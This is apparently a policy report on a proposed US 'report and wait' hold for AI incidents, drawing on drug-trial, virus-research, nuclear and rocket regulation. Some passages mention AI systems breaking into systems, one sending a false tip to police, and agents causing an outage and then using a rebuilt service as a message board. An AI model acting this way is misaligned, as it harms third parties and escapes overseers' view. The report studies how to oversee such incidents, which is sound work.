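On 19 November Rep. Trahan, its other lead sponsor, outlined a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revisions would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Depending on the wording, this power could fill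 much of the gap between reporting an incident and declaring an emergency.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and may want stronger safeguards than the sponsors negotiated in the old Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. Rep. Jayapal's rival proposal, the National AI Charter Act, would require AI companies to hold renewable federal charters and would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. It would also require high-risk systems to be tested in government facilities before release, which makes it closer to prior approval than to a hold.

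### Exceptions for urgent fixes

A badly written hold could stop a developer from making a dangerous model safer. If a model in public use is leaking customers' passwords, its developer should not have to wait for an official before fixing the leak. The rule should always permit steps that reduce what a model can do or reach, such as shutting it down, withdrawing its access to a website or returning to an earlier version. It should also always let developers warn the people affected without waiting.

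Retraining is harder to classify because a developer may sincerely describe it as a repair, but it is also an escalation and can make misconduct harder to detect. A sensible exception would let the developer patch the software around the model immediately and report the change the same day, but require it to wait for a quick answer from the authority before retraining the model. If people were in danger and only retraining could fix the problem, the developer could restrict public access while it waited. It could not do this effectively once it had published the model's weights, because other people could then run copies it does not control.

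### How quickly an authority could answer

How long a hold delays a developer depends heavily on how busy the authority is. The simplest model of a queue shows why. It assumes that reports arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate, and that a single team handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that the time each report takes varies randomly around a fixed average, following an exponential distribution, that nobody withdraws a report, and that the queue has no maximum length.

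Suppose the team can clear μ = 10 reports a week and λ reports arrive each week. The team is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average number of reports waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing this number by λ gives the average time from a report's arrival to the answer, 1/(μ − λ) weeks.

| Reports arriving per week | Share of time the team is busy | Average reports pending | Average time to an answer | Reports still unanswered after two weeks |
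|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | One-fifth of a week | Almost none |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | Half a week | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 week | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 weeks | 37% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 weeks | 82% |

For a team that can clear ten reports a week, moving from eight to 9.5 arrivals a week adds less than a fifth to the workload but makes the average wait four times as long. This happens because a team with almost no spare time takes a long time to catch up after a cluster of reports. With ten or more arrivals a week, the queue grows without limit. At 9.5 arrivals, raising the team's capacity from ten reports a week to 11 would cut the average wait from two weeks to about five days.

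The last column shows how often developers would resume without an answer under the default rule, which would let them resume after two weeks of silence. This would happen in 2 percent of cases at eight arrivals a week and in 37 percent at 9.5.

The scope of the freeze matters just as much. Suppose five developers send equal shares of the reports, and any pending report freezes all escalation at the company that sent it. Each company would be frozen about 44 percent of the time if eight reports arrived a week in total, and about 79 percent of the time if 9.5 did. Freezing only the model concerned would let most of the other work continue.

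Actual waits would probably be longer than the model predicts, because anomalies come in clusters. One faulty test environment can produce several on the same day, and a search of old records can turn up months' worth at once. Sorting reports by urgency would shorten the wait for the most serious cases but lengthen it for the others.

The US centre is poorly equipped for such work. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. The AP calls the centre "tiny" but gives no staff numbers. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

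If a serious incident took one reviewer two weeks, clearing ten reports a week would require 20 reviewers. If each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, they would use half of CAISSI's budget before any spending on model testing. Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but each answer would normally still take at least two weeks unless several people worked on the same report. Two weeks may be optimistic, since Anthropic needed six weeks of further work to correct its explanation of its own break-ins.

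A draft bill from June implied about $100 million a year for the centre. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that even with this funding, the centre's main constraints would be hiring experts, whom industry pays far more, and building secure computer systems for classified work.

### Four objections

Developers will object that a hold makes them lose time against their rivals. Alaga and Schuett accept that pausing could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars. They also pass on advice that would reduce the loss, which is to plan other projects for the idle computers and avoid promising release dates. With these precautions, losing half a week on one model is minor compared with a training run that lasts months. The objection becomes much stronger if the authority is slow, because a ten-week hold could lose a company its lead. A US hold also wouldn't bind a developer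 in China. Making domestic rivals pause too would spread the burden, but Alaga and Schuett warn that agreements to do so may break antitrust law. They add that with several auditors, a developer lagging behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Instead of making rivals pause, an authority could warn them and ask them to check for the same fault.

Officials with little expertise might not add much. They would have to hire people from the companies they oversee, which creates conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes such hiring without any safeguards. But there are only about five leading US developers, so the government could plausibly build one good team and do the work itself. Relying on private evaluators would be riskier, because the companies can limit their access or dismiss them.

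Acknowledgement also requires less of officials than clearance does. They can check that the freeze covers the right model, that the victims know about the incident, and that the new controls catch a replay of it. They should be more cautious about relying on the developer's explanation, which may change, as Anthropic's did after July.

Leaks are a more serious concern. A full report may describe an unreleased model, an unrepaired weakness or the company's training methods. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. A company with enemies in government worries instead that its secrets will reach people who want to use them against it. The rule can reduce the damage by keeping trade secrets out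 of the first report and letting reviewers read the most sensitive records at the developer's offices. But officials must see enough to judge the case, so some risk remains.

Companies may also present an acknowledgement as an endorsement. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had reviewed its model and let it continue, but this would mislead most readers. This is more likely while CAISSI publishes nothing that readers could compare with the company's version. Each acknowledgement should therefore include a short public section stating what officials read, what conditions they set and that the acknowledgement is not a finding of safety. The law should also prevent developers from using an acknowledgement as a defence if the model later causes harm. OpenAI may find that hard to oppose, since its own blueprint rejects blanket liability protection for severe harms.

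## Stopping rules in drug trials and virus research

Since at least 1987, US drug regulators have been able to halt a human trial by formal order, and the trial cannot resume until they agree. Some virus researchers have worked under a stricter condition that required them to stop, without being ordered to, if an experiment produced a virus that grew unexpectedly well. Both arrangements resemble the hold proposed for AI. Two cases show how such arrangements fail: a 2016 French drug trial in which a volunteer died, and a US-funded project at a laboratory in Wuhan.

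### Raising the dose in steps

In a *first-in-human trial*, researchers give people a drug that has been tested only in animals and in the laboratory. They start by giving a small group a dose so low that they expect it to do very little. They then check symptoms and blood samples before giving a larger dose to the next group. Many trials go through these steps twice, once with single doses and once with daily doses. The volunteers are often healthy and have nothing to gain medically, so it is hard to justify exposing them to a risk that someone already had reason to suspect.

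Each dose increase depends on what the researchers recorded at the previous dose. Suppose two volunteers develop blurred vision at 10 mg and nobody writes it down. The people deciding whether to go to 20 mg see no sign of a problem, and the next group takes twice as much of a drug that is already causing side effects. If the trial had stayed at 10 mg, the same omission would have done much less harm. An AI developer that trains a model further without reporting an anomaly takes a similar risk, because it makes the model more capable while the evidence against doing so is missing.

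Researchers can also limit the damage within a step by staggering the doses. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart, which was too little time to see how one man reacted before dosing the next. All six became critically ill. If the doctors had treated one man and waited a day, they would have injured one person instead of six. An AI developer could similarly run a single copy of a newly trained agent for a while before starting a thousand.

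### When the regulator's silence counts as permission

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. If the agency says nothing in that time, the trial may begin. To block the trial, the FDA must issue a *clinical hold*, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency's comments are purely advisory unless a hold order comes with them.

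If the FDA puts a proposed trial on hold, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial has already begun, the company may not recruit new people and give them the drug, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*. Patients already taking it generally have to stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can cover one trial or every trial of the drug under the same application, and it can be complete or partial. The FDA can therefore stop only the part of the work that worries it, much as an AI authority might freeze one model and not the whole company.

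While a trial is running, the company must report serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company has 7 days from when it first receives the information. Otherwise, it has 15 days from when it determines that the event must be reported. A company can delay the 15-day deadline by putting off that determination, a weakness shared by New York's AI law. Neither report stops the trial by itself, because an official has to decide to impose a hold. US drug regulation thus combines a wait before the trial starts with report-only rules while it runs.

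Once a trial is on hold, the FDA's silence no longer allows it to proceed, and the company must wait for the agency's permission to resume. The company first has to answer every issue raised in the hold order. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, a limit that Congress added in the 1990s. This deadline doesn't cover the time the company takes to prepare its answer. A company that needed four months to repeat an animal study and then waited the full 30 days would lose about five months.

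The agency's deadline to reply starts only when the company's answer is complete, so a company gains nothing by sending a thin one. An AI rule could borrow this feature to deal with developers that file nearly empty reports. It could also borrow the principle that the agency's silence allows a new trial to begin but does not lift a hold. Before a trial begins, nobody has seen the drug harm a person, and requiring written approval for every harmless proposal would cause a lot of pointless delay. A hold follows a specific concern, which the passage of 30 days does not resolve.

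### The Rennes trial

The drug in the French case was BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial developed it and hired a French firm, Biotrial, to test it on healthy volunteers in Rennes. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, approved the trial on 26 June 2015 after asking for more information several times. The fullest account is *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), by two inspectors of the French social affairs ministry. The minister requested an inquiry, and the head of their inspectorate assigned them to it the day after Biotrial formally notified the regulator.

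Biotrial began with single doses, raising them in eight steps from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In the first group, two people took the drug or a placebo a day before the other six. In later groups, everyone took their doses together. Nobody had a serious reaction, even at 100 mg.

Biotrial then gave new groups of eight volunteers a daily dose for ten days. In each group, six received the drug and two a placebo. The dose doubled from group to group, from 2.5 mg to 5, 10 and 20 mg, then increased by a factor of 2.5 to 50 mg. No volunteer at 50 mg started before the others. By the fifth day, those on 50 mg had taken 250 mg in total, more than anyone in an earlier group had taken over the full ten days.

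Headaches and disturbed vision among some volunteers in the 10 mg group may have been a warning. These effects were reversible, fairly common in such trials and absent from the 20 mg group, so d'Autume and Duhamel do not think Biotrial should have suspended the trial. They do think it should have responded by monitoring volunteers' nervous systems more closely. The companies also chose the 50 mg dose before measurements of how the 20 mg group had absorbed and cleared the drug were available. The inspectors found that this was not cautious enough.

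They reconstructed the following days in January 2016 from medical records, interviews and the companies' own accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 6 January | Eight volunteers begin daily treatment at 50 mg, six with the drug and two with a placebo |
| Sunday 10 January, about 9:00 | One volunteer has minor symptoms, and different ones two hours later |
| About 18:30 | Other volunteers draw a staff member's attention to his condition; the duty doctor finds alarming signs |
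| 20:23 | A Biotrial doctor asks for his transfer to the university hospital, which registers him at 21:28 |
| Monday 11 January, 7:30 | The hospital calls its neurologist back to him |
| From 8:00 | Biotrial gives the other seven volunteers their sixth dose |
| About 9:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
| Afternoon | Bial and Biotrial agree to suspend the trial |
| Wednesday 13 January | Biotrial emails the regulator that it has decided to stop the study |
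| Thursday 14 January, 16:49 | Biotrial sends the regulator an urgent message about the reactions and the measures taken |
| 13 to 15 January | The other five volunteers on the drug enter hospital |

The first volunteer died a few days later. Of the other five, four had serious neurological problems and one had no symptoms. All five had taken five doses before the first volunteer went to hospital, so it is unclear how much harm the sixth dose did.

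#### What the inquiry faulted

D'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings. Biotrial gave the sixth dose without asking the hospital how the sick man was. It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented, although the form they had signed promised them any significant new information. The two companies were also late in telling the regulator. The inspectors write that the companies informed the regulator on 14 January, three days after suspending the trial, but the inspectors' list of messages also includes the email of 13 January.

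Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back and that the hospital had not called. One said that nobody had asked themselves the question. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation. The trial's stopping rule suspended dose increases if at least half a group had *severe* reactions, meaning ones that prevented normal daily activities. It set no threshold for *serious* reactions, the official category for those that threaten life or put someone in hospital, so one critically ill volunteer out of eight did not trigger it. It also had no provision for stopping the daily doses within a group.

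A hold for AI could have the same gap. If it barred a developer only from starting a larger training run, the developer could keep training the same model, just as Biotrial kept giving the same dose.

Biotrial rejected the findings. It argued that French law obliged the hospital to keep it informed and that no rule required it to ask for updates. It said that at eight o'clock on Monday nobody had established what was wrong with the man or whether the drug was responsible, so there was nothing significant to tell the other volunteers. It added that no law requires new consent after every adverse event. It defended the late notice by saying that suspending the trial had been a precaution and not a safety measure, which would have required immediate notice. It also complained that the inspectors had denied it a fair hearing and tried to pressure people, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's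 *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*.

The inspectors agreed with the company that the rules were unclear. French law required immediate notice of a new fact that affected volunteers' safety, but it also gave companies up to 7 days to report an unexpected, life-threatening reaction and 15 days for other serious ones. Biotrial had relied on the 7 days. The contract with Bial also left unclear which company should report what. The hospital's doctors later refused to give the companies details from the patients' files, citing medical confidentiality, which made it harder to write a report.

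The rest of the defence is weak. Biotrial's letter to the hospital on Sunday evening had mentioned a possible link with the drug. Biotrial didn't know on Monday morning that the man was getting worse because it hadn't asked, and the inspectors concluded that its duty to protect the other volunteers included asking. An AI developer could use the same defence after an anomaly, and say truthfully that it had no evidence of a dangerous cause when it resumed training. The hold should therefore start with the event itself, before anyone knows the cause. If the trial's rules had stopped all dosing whenever a volunteer entered hospital, the seven would not have received the sixth dose, whatever Biotrial believed about the cause or the man's condition.

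Prompt reporting alone would probably not have prevented that dose. Only about ten and a half hours, on a Sunday night, passed between the man's arrival at the hospital and the next round of dosing. In that time the regulator would have had to receive a report, understand it and issue an order. The inspectors criticised the delay mainly because early notice could have protected people in other trials of similar drugs. An authority can act in time to protect those people, but protecting people in the original trial requires an automatic stop.

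#### The rules after Rennes

The health minister, Marisol Touraine, said the regulator had followed the rules in force, but that these needed to be stricter and clearer (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Après Rennes, Marisol Touraine renforce la sécurité des volontaires aux essais*). She gave Biotrial a month to submit an action plan or lose its authorisation for such trials. She also announced tougher conditions for first-in-human trials and inspections of every authorised centre within the year. The government noted in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale that the inquiry had not considered the failings serious enough to suspend Biotrial's authorisation as a precaution.

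The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on early trials in 2017 to cover repeated doses more fully and to ask companies to define in advance what will stop the dosing. In the 2007 version, the agency had already said that volunteers' safety must come first. Biotrial's staff would surely have agreed with that principle on the Monday morning, but it didn't specify when to stop dosing.

### A limit on virus growth

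EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, worked under an instruction that specified when to stop. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work. In May 2016 NIH warned EcoHealth that some planned experiments, which combined parts of different coronaviruses, might fall under a US government pause on funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous.

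EcoHealth replied that this was highly unlikely, and proposed a safeguard. If a combined virus grew better than the original by more than a set amount, EcoHealth would immediately stop all experiments with that virus, inform NIH and help to decide what to do next. NIH accepted in July 2016 and made stopping a condition of the work. The rule closely resembled report and wait.

NIH wrote a looser version for the project's fifth year, which began in June 2018. According to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, NIH's parent department, EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately if a virus grew more than one log (a factor of ten) better than natural strains, and further work might then need an outside review. The auditors mention no duty to stop in this version.

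EcoHealth started its fifth-year report in NIH's online system in July 2019. The report was due by the end of that September, but EcoHealth did not submit it until 3 August 2021. NIH's manual required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that anyone did so until July 2021. By then NIH had cancelled, reinstated and suspended the grant without having read the report. In June 2020, when the report was almost nine months overdue, NIH also awarded EcoHealth a new grant with another stop-and-notify condition.

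The overdue report described an experiment on mice that carried the human version of a protein to which some coronaviruses attach. After reading it, NIH concluded that one of the viruses had crossed the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this at once. In a letter to a member of Congress, NIH (2021) wrote that EcoHealth had submitted the report only in response to NIH's enforcement efforts. NIH also said that the viruses were genetically very distant from the one that causes COVID-19, and it told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments were connected to the pandemic.

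#### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth maintained that it had reported the result on time. It told the auditors that its fourth-year report, emailed to NIH in April 2018, already covered the same experiment, and that it heard no objection when it discussed the report with NIH by phone in July. It also said that the grant document did not contain the words "immediately notify" and that NIH had never set a deadline.

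It also disputed the science. The limit concerned growth, which virologists normally measure by counting infectious virus. The Wuhan laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include copies from dead or incomplete viruses. The difference involved few mice and appeared only early in the experiment.

The auditors, who did not assess the science, agreed with NIH that a routine progress report is no substitute for immediate notice. They read the grant terms as requiring immediate notice, but found that NIH had never properly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should give it. NIH could not tell whether the two annual reports covered the same experiment.

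EcoHealth's argument about timing creates a problem for its own case, because a result from the fourth year probably fell under the 2016 condition, which required the researchers to stop as well as report. EcoHealth could still answer that the virus never crossed the limit. The dispute shows how much a numerical limit can leave open. To make "ten times better" exact, the grant terms would also have had to specify what to count and at what point in the experiment. A limit on an AI model's test score would need the same care, since a developer could argue about which version of the test counts or how many attempts the model gets.

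Requiring NIH to reply could have settled much of this in 2018. If officials had been required to acknowledge the fourth-year report and state what they had read in it, they would have had to notice the result or ask about it. Instead, EcoHealth took the absence of complaints as a sign that all was well. It made the same argument about the late report, saying that NIH had renewed the grant and let the work continue.

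The two sides also disagree about why the fifth-year report was late. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, testified that NIH's system had locked the organisation out when it tried to submit the report. An NIH official testified that a forensic audit had found no evidence of this and that EcoHealth could have filed on time, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024). The inspector general's auditors found that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report in July 2019, but did not find that it had mentioned a problem with access. Even if EcoHealth was locked out, it could have emailed the result in a few minutes.

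In November 2021, NIH tried to check the experiment by asking for the laboratory notebooks and original data from the Wuhan institute, but it failed. EcoHealth's contract entitled it to see these records, but it told the auditors that the institute had not responded. EcoHealth blamed the political climate and pointed out that NIH had ended the funding 18 months before the request. In a January 2022 letter, NIH also questioned the quality of EcoHealth's own record-keeping, after having to obtain an animal-welfare approval directly from another university (NIH, 2022).

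HHS cut off EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and began proceedings to *debar* it, which means excluding it from federal funding. EcoHealth and Daszak proposed a settlement in September, and HHS issued an amended notice in December, according to the department's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). On 17 January 2025 HHS debarred both for five years, as the House Oversight Committee announced in *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The Republican-led committee credited the decision to evidence from its own subcommittee. The penalty was severe, but it came more than five years after the missing report was due, too late to affect the experiments.

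### Who decides, and who finds out

In both cases, the people doing the work made the first judgement about whether an anomaly mattered.

| | Rennes | EcoHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who first judged the anomaly | Biotrial's doctors | EcoHealth, using results from Wuhan |
| Whether the work had to stop automatically | No, unless half the group had severe reactions, and then only dose increases | Yes under the 2016 condition; apparently not under the 2018 one |
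| How the lapse came to light | Volunteers became seriously ill, which led to an official inquiry | NIH requested the overdue report and read the result in it |
| Time from the event or due date until the authority knew | Three to four days after the first volunteer entered hospital | About 22 months after the report was due |

The last row reflects how visible the harm was. Biotrial could not have hidden a dying volunteer for long, because a hospital, his family and soon the press knew about him. No one outside the project could see the mouse results. Most AI anomalies resemble the mouse results, since they injure nobody and are recorded in a developer's logs. A regulator that waits for them to become visible will usually wait a long time, so it needs to notice when an expected report does not arrive. An automatic reminder in NIH's system would have cost almost nothing and could have shortened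 the delay by well over a year.

EcoHealth's automatic stop also depended on a measurement that only the Wuhan laboratory could make, and NIH had no direct relationship with that laboratory. By the time NIH wanted to verify the result, it had no way to get the laboratory's notebooks. An AI developer that hires an outside company to test its models could leave an authority in the same position, with the logs on a contractor's computers, perhaps abroad. It would be safer to require the developer to keep its own copy of those logs from the first day of testing, when the contractor still wants the work and so has a reason to agree.

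## Permission to restart in nuclear power and spaceflight

EcoHealth and NIH never settled whether a virus had grown too well, partly because the grant terms did not specify how to measure growth. US nuclear regulation largely avoids such disputes by tying its strictest shutdown rule to limits on quantities that instruments can measure, such as pressure. A reactor that exceeds one of these limits must shut down and stay shut until the regulator authorises a restart. Rocket companies work under a looser rule, which covers almost any launch that goes wrong but lets the company investigate its own failure and sometimes fly again before it has found the cause.

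### What a reactor operator must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires licensees to call quickly about a serious event and submit a written analysis later. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for the call, and *Licensee event report system* covers the written report.

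| Deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| One hour | An emergency that the operator has declared; a permitted departure from the plant's technical specifications |
| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require; an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor; a safety-related event about which the operator plans a press release |
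| Eight hours | Serious degradation of a safety barrier; a fault that could have stopped a vital safety system from working; the transfer of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility |
| 60 days | A written report on most serious events, with causes and planned corrections |

The 60-day deadline runs from discovery, but most of the shorter deadlines run from the event. This is fair when control-room staff can see the event as it happens, but it would be much harsher on an AI developer. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a deadline of a few hours from the event would have passed long before anyone knew there was something to report.

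The press-release clause is meant to keep the NRC from first learning about a safety problem from the news. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write and would place little burden on developers.

Once an event has triggered a call, the operator must immediately tell the NRC about any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of its own assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This last duty is the closest that nuclear regulation comes to requiring reports of anomalies. Engineers don't have to know the cause or decide whether the behaviour is dangerous before they report it. But the duty applies only during an event that is already reportable. If a similar rule had covered the outage that OpenAI's agents caused on 4 July 2026, OpenAI would also have had to report that, four days later, the agents were using the rebuilt service as a message board,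 whether or not anyone understood why.

The written report must be clear to a knowledgeable reader who has never seen the plant. It must explain how the operator discovered each failure, mention similar events at the same plant and name someone who can answer questions. The operator must also list other systems that could have done the job of those that failed, which shows whether the plant still had a working defence or avoided harm by luck. California does not require its short incident reports on AI to include this information.

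The NRC has narrowed these reporting duties more than once. In *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, it concluded from experience that it should require early reports only where they would help it do its job. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), it also cut reporting of events with little or no safety significance. An AI authority will probably also ask for too much at first, and it will need a way to drop the reports nobody uses.

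### The limit that keeps a reactor shut

Most of these reports do not stop a reactor from running. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, set the conditions for stopping. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* distinguishes three kinds of failure by how much discretion each leaves the operator.

| What went wrong | What the operator must do | Who permits the restart |
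|---|---|---|
| Equipment falls below the minimum needed for safe operation | Shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow | The operator, once the equipment meets the minimum again |
| An automatic safety system does not work as required | Take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown; notify the NRC and review the cause | The operator |
| The reactor exceeds a safety limit | Shut down, notify the NRC and review the cause | The NRC |

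A *safety limit* is a bound on a quantity such as temperature or pressure, chosen to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. According to NRC training material, if a plant's safety analysis assumes that reactor coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes the limit. The operator proposes the specifications when it applies for its licence, so it can't easily complain later that the limit is arbitrary.

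The rule sets no deadline for the NRC's decision, and the reactor stays shut until the NRC approves a restart. The industry can accept this open-ended wait because most plants never expect to face it. Operators must set the automatic protective devices to act before the reactor reaches a safety limit, so exceeding one should be rare, and the regulator has time to examine each case closely. A pressure reading is also hard to dispute, although an operator can still conceal an event, as some Japanese nuclear companies did.

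Fixed numerical limits go out of date. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting reactor owners justify alternatives to many existing numerical criteria, because these reflected the knowledge and technology available when the agency wrote them, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of the year. Limits for AI models would need revising much more often, since the models change within months.

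### Salem and Davis-Besse

A narrow trigger also misses serious failures. On 22 February 1983, one of the reactors at the Salem plant in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down, but the breakers that should have responded did not open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand. The staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed, and they restarted the reactor. On 25 February the same breakers failed again, and an operator again had to intervene. Investigators recognised the first failure only after the second.

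Today's hold on restarts might not have helped, because a failed automatic shutdown requires a notice and a review but no permission to restart. Even the notice depends on somebody recognising the failure. Before restarting the reactor, the staff needed to compare the time of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened. The NRC later asked operators to show how they would review the cause of every unplanned shutdown and decide that a restart was safe.

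AI developers could make the same mistake. If an engineer stops a misbehaving agent by hand, the run ends safely and the team may never ask why the automatic control did nothing. A review before restart should therefore establish both what the agent did and what stopped it.

The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misled its regulator, the NRC. In late 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors of this type and drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC required the plant to get its approval before restarting, and gave that approval in March 2004, about two years after the shutdown.

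The outage cost the owner roughly $600 million, including replacement electricity. In 2006 the operating company agreed to pay $28 million, about a twentieth of that, to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the NRC before the discovery. The NRC had let the reactor run several weeks longer than its draft order would have allowed, relying partly on the company's account of earlier inspections. A regulator with the power to stop work can still make a bad decision if the company supplies most of the evidence.

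Davis-Besse also shows that the NRC can control a restart without waiting for a reactor to exceed a safety limit. The NRC did so at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and, years after the breaker failures, again at Salem. According to a review excerpted in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, the operators had shut both plants for violating NRC regulations and had to deal with many long-standing safety problems before the NRC would allow a restart. A purely numerical trigger would probably miss this kind of slow decline, so a regulator also needs some discretion. But that discretion makes it harder for the operator to predict when the hold will end.

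### When a rocket may fly again

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States and must both regulate and promote the industry. It calls failures *mishaps*, and its 2021 definition covers nine outcomes, from a death or the malfunction of a safety-critical system to a launch that does not go as planned. The fullest account of the system is *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

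The FAA's definition of a mishap has an exception for certain damage during tests that the company coordinated with the agency beforehand. Requiring advance coordination makes it harder for a company to decide after an accident that it was only running a test. California's AI law also has an exception, for deception in evaluations designed to bring it out, but the developer doesn't have to tell the state about the evaluation in advance.

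The FAA has long used several reporting deadlines. For experimental flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mishap reporting, responding, and investigating* (2011) required immediate notice of an accident or of a mishap involving a death or serious injury. It allowed 24 hours to give notice of other mishaps and five days to submit a preliminary written report.

A mishap does not suspend the company's licence, but the company must find and make the corrections needed to prevent a recurrence before it flies again, unless the FAA approves otherwise. The FAA accepts the company's plan for investigating mishaps as part of the licence application, so the procedure is already in place when a mishap occurs.

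Since 2020 the FAA has also let some companies return to flight before they have finished investigating a mishap. The company asks for a *public safety determination*, and the FAA considers whether a safety-critical system caused the mishap. It also considers the consequences, the existing safety analysis and the performance of the company's safety staff. In the first such case, a battery failure reduced a rocket's thrust and kept it from reaching orbit. By March 2023 the FAA had approved four of these early returns.

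This approach makes sense because the FAA is responsible for protecting the public, and a customer can lose a satellite without anyone on the ground being in danger. But it depends on the company's own list of which systems are critical to safety. The FAA has acknowledged elsewhere that a fault that harmed nobody on one flight could, if uncorrected, endanger the public on another in different conditions.

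### The Starship intervals

Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing, has had enough mishaps to show how long the FAA's decisions take. Its first flight ended in an explosion in April 2023. After the investigation, SpaceX had to take 63 corrective actions before it could apply for a licence for the second flight, according to *FAA's launch mishap investigations need a rethink, government report finds*. The table gives selected cases.

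| Mishap | FAA decision | Days from mishap to decision | Next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1, 20 April 2023 | Investigation closed on 8 September 2023 | 141 | 18 November 2023 |
| Flight 2, 18 November 2023 | Investigation closed on 26 February 2024 | 100 | 14 March 2024 |
| Flight 7, 16 January 2025 | Return to flight approved on 28 February 2025, with the investigation still open | 43 | 6 March 2025 |
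| Flight 12, 22 May 2026 | Investigation closed on 13 July 2026 | 52 | Possible from 16 July 2026 |
| Flight 15, 13 November 2026 (probable mishap) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The shorter intervals don't prove that the FAA has become less careful, because the failures differed. The first flight destroyed the whole rocket. After Flight 12, the FAA reviewed the failed return of the booster, the lower stage that lifts the spacecraft off the ground (BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026)). Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported the hold five days after the flight. SpaceX could have launched again three days after the FAA lifted the hold, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026).

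The clearest test of an early return came after Flight 7, when the FAA let Flight 8 launch while the investigation of Flight 7 was still open. Flight 8 also broke apart, and both flights scattered debris above airline traffic over the Caribbean. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* reports that after Flight 7 at least 21 planes appeared to make sudden turns to leave or avoid an emergency no-fly zone. SpaceX later said that the two failures had different causes, so completing the first investigation might not have prevented the second failure. But the FAA had let the rocket return to the same busy area before its safety margins there were settled. Before Flight 9, the FAA nearly doubled the airspace it closed in advance.

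Starship Flight 15 shows how much a broad definition of a mishap leaves to the regulator's judgment. The booster abandoned its planned catch at the launch tower and exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, while the spacecraft reached orbit and released its satellites, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. SpaceX blamed a guidance problem, according to the headline of *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*. Losing a booster that the company meant to recover looks like a mishap, but it might not count as one if it fell within an exception that the FAA had agreed to beforehand.

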